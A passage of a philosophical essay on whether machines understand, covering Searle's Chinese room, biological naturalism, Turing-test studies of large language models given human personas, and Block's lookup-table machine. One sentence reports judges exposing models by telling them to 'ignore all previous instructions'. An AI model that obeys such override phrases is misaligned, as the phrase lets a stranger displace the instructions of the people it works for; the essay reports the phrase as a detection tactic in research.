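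The principle also applies only to systems that share the fine-grained organization of a brain. A program could converse well without any such organization, so the principle covers less than supporters of strong AI might hope.

### Causal powers and simulated storms

Searle holds that understanding is a biological phenomenon that brains cause through their chemistry and structure. He thinks Martian brains might have the same causal powers, but that stones, toilet paper and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff". A computer simulation copies the formal pattern of a process but not its causal powers. A simulated rainstorm drenches nobody, and simulated lactation produces no milk. Searle thinks it is just as silly to expect a simulated brain to understand.

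Some critics at Berkeley answered that AI was not limited to digital computers. They argued that whatever the brain's special powers turn out to be, engineers will eventually build devices that have them, and this will be artificial intelligence too. Searle called this the many mansions reply. His only objection, a correct one, was that it trivialized strong AI by replacing a precise thesis, that mental processes are computations on formal symbols, with a promise to build whatever works. Searle and these critics still agree that a machine could someday understand a story, which is some encouragement to people who care more about that question than about the thesis.

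The rainstorm example is less decisive than it first appears. As Seth says, a simulation is sure to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. Computation is sufficient for anything that is itself a computation, but not for storms or digestion. A simulated calculator, for example, really does give you the sum, as a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out. We can't know whether understanding is more like rain or addition without already knowing whether computation is enough for it. Some philosophers add that simulated people would get wet in a simulated storm, but Seth replies that this assumes a simulation can contain experience.

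Critics also mention artificial hearts, which seem to be real hearts made of different materials. Searle can agree, because an artificial heart has the power that matters, which is to pump blood, and a computer model of a heart does not. But the comparison also creates a problem for him, because a simulated Chinese speaker, unlike a simulated heart, can do the original's job of answering questions in Chinese equally well. Searle has to say that understanding is more than answering questions, and that the simulation lacks it.

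In 1990 Searle extended his argument to networks of neurons by imagining a gym full of people who speak only English and carry out the operations of a network that answers questions in Chinese. Since none of them understands Chinese, he concluded that the network doesn't either. Searle rightly warns that we can't infer that a simulation has a property because the original has it. Copeland accuses him of making the same mistake in reverse, by inferring that the network lacks understanding because the simulation lacks it. We couldn't conclude that an aircraft can't fly from the fact that its flight simulator never leaves the ground.

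Searle could reply that, according to strong AI, running the program is enough for understanding, and the people in the gym do run it. This works against the view that the program alone produces understanding, but not against the view that a physical network understands partly because of features the program leaves out. Copeland adds that brains may have basic operations that nobody could carry out by hand, such as genuinely random ones, in which case neither the operator nor the gym could fully simulate a brain. This does little to help strong AI, since an ordinary computer program couldn't fully simulate one either.

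The main weakness in Searle's positive view is that he never says which causal powers matter. Brains have many, such as producing heat and using up sugar, that presumably don't make anyone understand Chinese. Steven Pinker thinks that the relevant powers come from the way neurons connect to process information, and Margaret Boden similarly says that the biochemistry matters only for the information it carries. If they are right, a machine could have the powers too. Searle needs some reason to think that the chemistry contributes something else. He accuses his opponents of a kind of dualism because they separate the mind from the physical brain, but this isn't such a reason, since a mind could be physical without depending on a particular material, just as a clock can be made of brass or plastic.

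Evolution makes the problem harder, because natural selection works on what animals do. If a creature that only simulated understanding would find food and avoid predators just as well, selection could not have favoured real understanding, and it is unclear why anybody has it. Searle might reply that evolution could only work with living tissue, and that in living tissue real understanding was the easiest way to produce the behaviour. This is possible, but it is a guess about biology, and the Chinese room provides no evidence for it.

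### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Searle presumably meant that the pipes lack consciousness, since he later tied genuine intentionality to it. Chalmers thinks consciousness was the real issue all along. The philosopher Terry Horgan agreed with Searle in 2013 that genuine intentionality requires inner states with a felt character.

This point has some merit. When a sentence in a foreign language suddenly makes sense, part of what changes is how it feels to hear it. The operator never has this experience with Chinese, which may be why Searle is so sure that the operator understands none of it.

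But someone's feeling of understanding can differ from his ability to respond correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person who hears the question "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and has the conscious experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14, yet answers "12". If he always answered the question he was actually asked, and could explain his answer, it would be perverse to say that he had misunderstood it because of how it felt. We also credit toddlers and dogs with understanding a few words without first working out what their experience is like. Searle can reply that this seems natural because toddlers and dogs are conscious in some way.

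If Searle is right that understanding requires consciousness, Block's telephone example is a problem for functionalism about understanding as well as about pain, and Chalmers's arguments about ketchup bear on whether a machine could understand Chinese.

### The current defence of biology

Searle called his view biological naturalism. Seth uses the same name for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he gives the positive account that Searle left out. In his view, the brain constantly predicts incoming signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of these signals come from inside the body, and predicting them helps to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions, and perhaps a basic feeling of being alive, come from this self-regulation. Each neuron involved also keeps itself alive by rebuilding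 its own parts. A computer doesn't rebuild itself, and its software can move to another machine, but Seth doubts that anyone could separate what a brain does from what it is.

In one of Seth's examples, the researcher Adrian Thompson used a process modeled on evolution to find new ways of configuring computer chips, and some of the results worked only at certain room temperatures. This illustrates how evolution can make a function depend on its material, but the chips weren't alive. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. Another reply, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and argues that it is very unlikely anyone can set convincing limits on what consciousness could be made of. Seth already allows that life might not have to be based on carbon.

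Block defended a more cautious view in his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* *Evidencing Biological Naturalism* (Chirimuuta 2026) describes Block's question as whether consciousness is determined by a computational role or by the material that fills that role, called the realizer. For example, aspirin and paracetamol can both play the role of relieving a headache, but aspirin also thins the blood, because of what it is and not because of that role. Block suggests that consciousness might be like the thinning of the blood. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, he admits that someone could describe the realizers as further computations, but argues that anyone who keeps describing lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational.

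Consciousness may depend on a brain's chemistry, a possibility that computational theories often ignore. But *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a physical difference between a brain and a simulation doesn't show that the difference matters. Every brain that we know to be conscious has both the organisation and the chemistry, so it is hard to find out which is responsible. For example, some research suggests that people lose consciousness under anaesthetics when the flow of information across the cortex breaks down, which fits functionalism. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics act on mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which would favour a biological explanation. Both could be true, since a cell with a disrupted energy supply may also stop passing on information.

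Seth and Block defend a claim about consciousness that does not depend on Searle's claim about understanding. Seth says that intelligence is about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of it may be the real thing, and he accepts that computers play chess. On the podcast Mindscape in 2026, Block distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like, from access consciousness, which makes information available for reasoning, deciding and reporting. He thinks that machines may have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. If the water pipes had only access consciousness, they could use what they had read about the hamburger to draw conclusions and answer questions without experiencing anything. Searle would refuse to call this understanding, but he would be relying on his theory of consciousness, since we could not settle the question by inspecting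 the valves or asking the man who turns them.

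## What success in conversation is evidence of

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had written it. He thought a machine might easily signal pleasure or grief, but that no machine could feel them. Turing quoted the passage a year later, called it the argument from consciousness, and took it as a denial that his test was valid. His answer is still the best-known defence of judging machines by what they say.

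### Turing's oral examination

Turing argued that if good answers never count as evidence of thought, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same standard, people could be sure only of their own minds, a view called solipsism. Turing conceded that this might be the most logical view, though it makes communication difficult. People avoid arguing about it forever by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and his test in effect extends that convention to machines.

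Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of his game. In a viva voce, or oral examination, they question students to find out whether they understand something or have learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagines a viva for a machine whose sonnet begins with the line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr. Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine doubts that he is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing didn't think Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an "easy contrivance". He took that phrase to mean something like a recording of a person reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it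 on.

The examination is the stronger part of this reply, because a recording can't answer unexpected questions. The threat of solipsism is weaker, because Jefferson could reject the test and still believe that other people have minds. They have brains like his and grew up much as he did. That is evidence beyond what they say, and he has nothing like it for a machine.

An oral examination also depends on what examiners know about students. No student can memorize an answer to every question an examiner might think of, so one who answers well has probably understood. A machine may have a far larger memory, and a present-day language model was probably trained on many discussions of Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. That doesn't show the model is parroting them, but it makes parroting harder to rule out.

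### Other minds and convincing robots

Some of Searle's critics at Yale made a similar point, now called the other minds reply. They said that behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer passes the same behavioural tests, we must credit it with understanding too. Searle, who thought this deserved only a short answer, wrote that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He argued that this must be more than running a program and producing the right output, since the operator does both without understanding Chinese.

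Searle is right that how we recognize understanding and what understanding is are different questions. A doctor may recognize measles by its spots, but measles is a viral infection, and a child who paints spots on his face doesn't have it. Still, a doctor who accepts spots as evidence in one child needs a reason to reject them in another. Searle's reason for treating the computer differently from a person is the Chinese room argument. The other minds reply doesn't refute that argument, but it shows how much he depends on it. If the systems reply is correct, and we can't conclude from the operator's ignorance that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese, Searle has to rely on his claims about biology.

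Other critics, at Berkeley and Stanford, combined several replies. They imagined a robot with a computer in its skull, running a program that copies every synapse of a human brain, and behaving in a way that nobody can distinguish from a person. They said that if we consider all of this as one system, we would surely have to credit it with intentionality.

Searle conceded that it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to believe that the robot had intentionality, as long as we knew nothing more about it. Its appearance and behaviour would be enough to persuade us, so he considered the brain-shaped computer and the copied synapses irrelevant. But he argued that if we discovered a man inside matching symbols he couldn't read, we would give up the belief and regard the robot as an ingenious dummy. He thought we credit apes and dogs with mental states partly because we can't make sense of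 their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin made of stuff like our own.

Suppose a hospital scan after a fall shows that a colleague of twenty years has processors where her brain should be. On Searle's view, her friends should conclude that she never understood anything they told her. Some people would, but I suspect many would instead conclude that processors can support understanding. Finding a man inside a machine seems to be stronger evidence against understanding than finding a chip, perhaps because the man has a mind of his own that clearly isn't following the conversation. Searle thinks the two discoveries should count equally, since the man and the chip do the same work.

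### The intentional stance

Dennett denies that Searle and his critics have any further fact to disagree about. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as we do when we set an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we ask what it believes and wants, and expect it to act accordingly. Someone playing against a chess computer can't work through its circuits, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett argued that if we can reliably predict a wide variety of a thing's behaviour from the intentional stance, it really has beliefs, and that having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

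To avoid attributing beliefs too freely, Dennett asks whether doing so helps us predict anything we couldn't already. If we suppose that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move, but we knew that already. Attributing beliefs is much more useful with the Chinese room. Someone outside who asks whether the angry customer left a tip can predict the answer in a moment by supposing that the respondent has followed the story, while predicting it from the rulebook might take years.

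Searle replies that a useful description can still be false. Water runs downhill as if it wanted to reach the sea, but it has no wants. An actor is a harder case for Dennett. During a play, we can predict what an actor will do by supposing that he believes his wife is dead, although he doesn't. Dennett can say that we should watch for longer, because the actor goes home to his wife after the performance, and only the beliefs of a man playing a part fit everything he does. This is a good answer, but it means that a short conversation may be poor evidence of what the speaker believes, even if beliefs are only patterns in behaviour.

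### Whether idle understanding could have evolved

Understanding may produce sensible talk in people while something else produces it in a machine. Some of Searle's critics argue instead that anything that behaves exactly as if it understood must understand, because natural selection could not have favoured an understanding that had no effect on behaviour. Searle never claimed that understanding does nothing in people, and the critics' conclusion doesn't follow, because a trait can evolve for an effect that something else can also produce. Kidneys evolved because they clean the blood, but a dialysis machine does this without being a kidney.

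The argument is more troublesome for Searle when surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one. If the patient's understanding disappears although every remaining cell fires as before, it must have depended on something in the old cells that made no difference to the pattern of firing. Searle could call understanding a by-product, like the redness of blood, which has no function but comes with the chemical that carries oxygen. But few people would accept that understanding a sentence has no effect on what they do next.

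We have some reason to treat an animal's behaviour as evidence of understanding, because its brain and ours evolved from a common origin and have similar functions. We have less reason to do so with a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text.

### Three claims about a machine that passes

Passing the Turing test could be what "thinking" means, a guarantee of thinking, or only evidence of it. Turing did not hold the first view, since he offered no definition of thinking and allowed that a machine might think and still do badly on the test. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor defended the third and weakest view, that passing is good inductive evidence of thinking, which later discoveries could overturn.

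If understanding Chinese were defined as passing a language test in Chinese, a story in which a man passes but nothing in the room understands Chinese would be contradictory, like one about a married bachelor. The Chinese room story doesn't seem contradictory, so it counts against that definition, even for people who think the room does understand. Whether passing guarantees understanding is a separate question. If nothing in the room understands Chinese, passing doesn't guarantee understanding, but someone who accepts the systems reply can still believe that it does.

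The Chinese room does not refute the claim that success in conversation is evidence of thinking. Searle nearly accepts this claim when he says that we would attribute intentionality to the robot "pending some reason not to", but he adds that learning that the robot runs on a program is such a reason. People who believe that the right program is enough for understanding will disagree.

### From Turing's forecast to ELIZA

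Turing forecast that an average interrogator questioning a computer with around 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage, or 125 megabytes, would be right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. Home computers had that much storage by 2000, but nobody had a program that could hold such a conversation.

Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, separates this prediction into two parts, one about the use of words and one about general educated opinion. The two seem to have diverged. Someone waiting for a chatbot to reply may say that it is thinking, but deny that it thinks if a philosopher asks.

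ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was the first program that people took for a conversational partner. It looked for keywords and rephrased the user's sentences as replies. If someone typed "I am worried about my exam", it might reply "How long have you been worried about your exam?" If it found no keyword, it said something like "Please go on." Weizenbaum had it imitate a psychotherapist, who can ask such questions without seeming ignorant. He was dismayed that people confided in it, and according to *Who are you?* (2026), he objected when others treated it as a candidate for the Turing test.

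PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built a few years later to imitate a paranoid patient, did undergo such tests. Psychiatrists who read interview transcripts did no better than chance at telling it from real patients. They were experts, but PARRY could avoid most questions it couldn't handle, because a suspicious patient can change the subject or refuse to answer. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, which gave it a similar excuse for poor answers. It fooled a third of the judges, and the organizers announced that it had passed because they treated Turing's forecast as the pass mark.

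### Machines that pass

Large language models changed the results of Turing tests. In the online game *Human or Not?*, more than 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a stranger who might be a person or a model. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68 per cent of the time overall, but only 60 per cent when the stranger was a bot. In a game with one stranger, though, every machine passes if the judge calls everybody human.

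In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) avoided this problem by using three parties. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. Choosing the machine therefore meant rejecting the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid workers from the website Prolific, and analyzed 1,023 games. The median game had eight messages.

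Some of the models received only a brief instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with the rules and some recent news. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted nineteen-year-old who likes video games, usually writes fewer than five words at a time, never ends a sentence with a period, and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. ELIZA took part as a check that the judges were paying attention.

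*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version, adds a study with 205 more Prolific workers in which every game lasted the full fifteen minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
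|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute studies, judges took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human in 73 per cent of games and correctly identified the real person in only 27 per cent. This easily meets Turing's forecast, though about twenty-five years after the date he gave. A lack of time is unlikely to explain the result, because judges in the longer games exchanged nearly three times as many messages and still did no better than chance against the two language models.

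In the five-minute games on Prolific, ELIZA fooled 27 per cent of judges, three points short of the 30 per cent threshold that people often take from Turing's forecast. Nobody believes that ELIZA understands anything. Fooling 30 per cent of judges therefore shows very little, and the three-party standard of 50 per cent is much better.

### What the judges noticed

In 61 per cent of the five-minute games the judges made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. To explain their verdicts, they most often mentioned writing style, followed by the flow of the conversation. One judge mistook the AI for the human with 87 per cent confidence, writing that A had "human vibes" and that B, who was the human, had "human imitation vibes". Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be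 so rude.

These reasons help explain how GPT-4.5 could seem human more often than people did. Jones and Bergen point out that judges compare each player with their own ideas of a human and an AI, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a real person does. They suggest that the human players might have equalled GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted teenager. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, because AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people.

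The effect of the persona supports him. The prompt didn't make GPT-4.5 more intelligent, but it roughly doubled the model's score, partly by keeping it from displaying its knowledge. Failing without the prompt therefore doesn't show a lack of understanding, since a few lines about slang and punctuation couldn't have supplied it. The models deserve some credit for following the prompt, because a person would need to know a good deal about teenagers to play one convincingly for fifteen minutes. But the prompt also makes the model like Dennett's actor, since judges can predict its behavior during the game by attributing to it the beliefs of the nineteen-year-old it is playing.

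Dennett defended the test in 1985 as a quick probe that nothing could pass without being able to do much else. He compared it to calling a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports event, and eat a certain dish of pike dumplings for lunch. A city that has all these things probably has much more, though they aren't what makes it great. He admitted that a small town could pass by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. A probe works only if nobody builds things to pass it. Language models are trained to imitate human writing, so a humanlike style is weaker evidence of other abilities in them than it would be in something that had learnt to talk for its own purposes.

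### Whether a better judge would see the difference

A machine may pass a Turing test because its answers are no different from a person's, or because the judge misses the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected written answers from people and from GPT models to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and kept only the correct ones. Each of 3,824 people then saw one pair of answers and had to pick out either the human's or the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task.

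People found GPT-5's answers harder to detect than GPT-4's. On a scale where zero means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to find GPT-5's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both when given the same tasks. A simple statistical model using twelve features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the source of 92.5 per cent of the GPT-5 pairs. Detectable differences therefore remained, but people still relied on length, which had helped them identify GPT-4's answers and no longer worked.

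The experiment used single written answers, not live conversation, and nobody had told the models to imitate people, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would have caught the persona in Jones and Bergen's games. But the result makes it very hard to define thinking as passing the test. If GPT-5 fools people today and they learn next year to look at its punctuation, it will fail a test it used to pass, even though it hasn't changed.

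Evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI helps people tell machines from humans. Jones and Bergen found no consistent benefit from knowing about language models or using chatbots often. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at spotting the machine's answer but not the human's. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which listeners made 2,968 judgments on spoken dialogues involving nine speech systems, none of which passed. The listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar.

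Adding people to the conversation doesn't necessarily make models easy to detect either. Di Maio and colleagues put 17 people and 19 models into anonymous group chats of four for three minutes at a time, and the participants still sometimes took a model for a person. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read whole discussions and judged which were real, and they were right 61 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen's judges did best when they said something bizarre or told the other player to ignore all previous instructions, although those judges may simply have been more skilful. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, paying judges for correct verdicts, letting them practise with feedback, and allowing games of an hour or more. These changes would test the machines more fairly than any of the studies above did.

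### Harder tests and the Total Turing Test

A harder Turing test isn't necessarily a better test of thinking. The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in 1990 that an unrestricted Turing test would detect only *human* intelligence. He imagined islanders whose only flying animals are seagulls, and who decide that something flies if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Anything that passes their test does fly, but helicopters and bats fail it. French thought judges could always expose a machine by asking about associations people pick up from living a human life, for example how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. A language model may have learnt many such associations from text, so his questions might no longer work, but his objection that the test detects only human intelligence still holds. Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026) notes that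 ChatGPT writes sonnets on demand, and an elephant's failure to do so doesn't prove that it is stupid.

Harnad proposed another kind of harder test in 1989, in the paper where he defended Searle. In the Total Turing Test, a robot must talk and also do everything else that people can do with objects and with one another, for a lifetime if necessary, without anyone being able to tell it from a person. It must say what a hamburger is and also find one, cook it and notice when it burns.

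Harnad thought that this test escapes the Chinese room. The operator can carry out any program by hand, but turning light into signals, as a camera does, isn't symbol manipulation. If he works only on the camera's output, he does just part of the robot's job, and his ignorance doesn't show that the whole robot lacks understanding. If he does the camera's job too and looks at the hamburger himself, he can see what the symbols are about. This is a better form of the systems reply because it explains why the operator isn't all that matters. Searle would answer that adding a camera to a program that understands nothing doesn't produce understanding. Harnad claimed only that we'd have no better reason to doubt that a robot that passed had a mind than we have to doubt that other people do, not that passing would prove it had one.

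Some critics consider even Harnad's test too easy. Paul Schweizer argued in 1998 that people count as intelligent partly because their kind invented languages, games and science, and that a robot which merely learns these from us has not shown as much intelligence. He wanted a community of robots to develop such things for themselves. This is a demanding standard, since hardly any individual person has invented a language. Others think Harnad's test demands too much because a mind doesn't need a body, as a much-discussed 2026 article argues.

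### The argument that the machines have arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They include a philosopher, a linguist and two specialists in AI and data science at the University of California San Diego. Their central argument, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, resembles the other minds reply. We infer that other people understand by observing what they say and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues ask that we treat machines the same way.

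Chen and colleagues don't rely on the Turing test alone. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence. The lowest includes ordinary conversation, and the middle one includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues think that current models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

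Some people answer the claim that intelligence needs a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. He shows that someone can display great intelligence without moving much. But he could see and hear, and he had learnt to talk as a child who could run about and pick things up. His later life therefore doesn't bear on Harnad's question of how words come to mean anything to a speaker.

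Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same behaviour. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they haven't seen before, but nobody infers that pigeons can reason flexibly. In a study of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the two often gave the same ratings for different reasons. When the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident verdicts.

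These are good reasons to distrust a single impressive result, but odd reasons to distrust behavioural evidence in general, since the researchers discovered the models' overconfidence by observing more of their behaviour. Their examples support longer and more varied tests, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues ask for. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also relied on a list of things that models could not yet do, and some of that list is out of date after the mathematical results of 2026.

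Vannacci's letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026), rejects the comparison with people altogether. He argues that we don't fully know how human minds work and have no explanation of people's behaviour that rivals understanding. With language models we do have one, because engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and this explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But if a complete explanation of the mechanism ruled out intelligence, people would no longer count as intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. Knowing that engineers trained a model to predict text also explains little about how it does so. Leon Bergen, whom Vannacci criticises, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

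Tim Maudlin made a more careful objection in a comment on the Daily Nous article. He thinks we are right to demand more from machines than from people, because we know more about people than what they say. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell us that an apple grew on a tree. It would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples and that some might be on the shelf. Similarly, when another person speaks sensibly, we know that a human brain produced the words, and we know from our own case what that involves. The same words are weaker evidence of thinking when they come from a machine built by a large team of engineers.

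This seems right, and it answers the charge of bias. But an imitation apple that looks perfect may still taste wrong, and we would be more impressed by one that tasted right and had seeds that grew. How much Maudlin's point matters depends on what the machine has done. We would expect a machine trained on human writing to sound like a nineteen-year-old whether or not it understood anything, but we would have less reason to expect a machine without understanding to solve a problem that no human had solved.

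## A machine that answers from a stored list

Searle's operator follows rules so elaborate that people can reasonably disagree about whether following them produces understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test but is so simple that hardly anyone wants to credit it with a mind. His example is the strongest argument that behaviour alone is not enough for intelligence, and a functionalist can accept it.

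Block began by improving the behaviourist's position. If "intelligent" meant "able to fool a judge", a machine's intelligence would depend on how gullible the judge was, and ELIZA had already shown how gullible people can be. He therefore attacked a better definition, in which conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The word "capacity" covers people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid, since they could reply sensibly even if they don't. Block used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, and he granted for the sake of argument that someone could define "sensible" without relying on a judge.

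This definition also avoids the usual objection to behaviourism, that people can pretend. An actor can behave as if he were in pain when he isn't. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, though Block's machine is meant to show that this is possible.

### The list and the tree

Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so fast, so the number of conversations that fit into an hour is enormous but finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far,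 and so on.

Block also describes a smaller version, a branching tree that stores one reply at each point. The table shows a complete tree for a test in which the judge speaks twice and chooses between two remarks each time.

| First remark | Stored reply | Second remark | Stored reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you like hamburgers? | Not burnt ones. | Why not? | They taste of charcoal. |
| Do you like hamburgers? | Not burnt ones. | What did I ask you? | Whether I like hamburgers. |
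| Do you like winter? | No, I hate it. | Why not? | My hands go numb. |
| Do you like winter? | No, I hate it. | What did I ask you? | Whether I like winter. |

The tree contains six replies, one for each opening remark and one for each of the four ways to continue. The machine answers "Why not?" differently in each conversation, so it seems to remember the first question. But its only record of that question is its current place in the tree, and somebody wrote all six replies before the judge arrived.

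A full-sized tree would work the same way, and Block says a machine that uses one "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun. Block concludes that the definition is wrong, because the machine has the capacity it describes but no intelligence. He also concludes that psychologism is true, meaning that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the inner processing that produces it.

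The idea is older than Block's paper. Drew McDermott notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that John McCarthy mentioned such a machine in 1956, and that McCarthy and Claude Shannon believed a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses.

Functionalists can agree with Block that the machine isn't intelligent, because nothing in its list plays the role of a belief or a goal. Block meant the example as a problem for some functionalists, who had said that inner differences can't matter to intelligence if they never affect behaviour. The example is a good reason to reject that claim, but functionalists don't need the claim to defend their theory.

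### Martians and a chess player

Denying that something is intelligent because of how it works inside may seem prejudiced. Block imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, enjoy their films and publish their papers in our journals. Then psychologists from both planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Perhaps we draw inferences directly from English sentences, while they first translate everything into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide that the Martians were therefore not intelligent.

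Psychologism doesn't require this. On this view, at least one kind of processing can't produce intelligent behaviour, but many other kinds may. Block admits that he can't say exactly what the list lacks, beyond a certain "richness" that may have to do with learning and general methods of solving problems, but he doesn't think he needs to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

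Block also denies that he is giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, then copies the second's reply in his game against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other. Once we know this, we no longer take the moves as evidence that Jones is good at chess, but we haven't changed what we mean by "good at chess". Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.

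The machine's answers reflect its programmers' intelligence, much as Jones's chess moves reflect the grandmasters'. Block adds in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because all it does is look things up, not because its answers come from other people. It would be just as stupid if an identical list had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

### How long the list would be

Using only 26 letters and a space, a judge could type 27<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>143</sup>, different strings of 100 characters, the length of an ordinary sentence. The list would need a reply to each one, including the gibberish that makes up most of them. The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole string, storing the list would take about 10<sup>63</sup> universes.

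Block counts only meaningful sentences. He supposes there are 10<sup>15</sup> of these that are twenty words long and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. McDermott allows longer remarks and about fifty exchanges, and arrives at a tree with well over 10<sup>17,000</sup> points.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair, since a definition of "planet" that applied to a football the size of the moon would be a bad one, even though nobody will ever make such a football. Block also speculates that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, which would let the list fit inside a head, but his argument doesn't need this.

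Turing, however, never offered a definition of thinking. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue, in work that McDermott cites, that Turing claimed only that whatever does well in his game *in the actual world* thinks, so an impossible machine is no counterexample. McDermott doesn't see what difference other possible worlds make, but the difference seems large. Block's list refutes the view that thinking simply is the capacity to pass, but it weakens the view that passing is good evidence of thinking much less, because no machine that anyone will ever talk to can work from such a list.

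Block suggests that programmers might shrink the list by limiting the vocabulary and adding some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott answers that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Suppose a judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that." The list needs a separate branch for every name a judge might give. A program can instead save the name in one place and use it whenever the judge asks. This is a sensible way to save space, but a program that keeps track of names, topics and facts is no longer a list, and it isn't obviously stupid.

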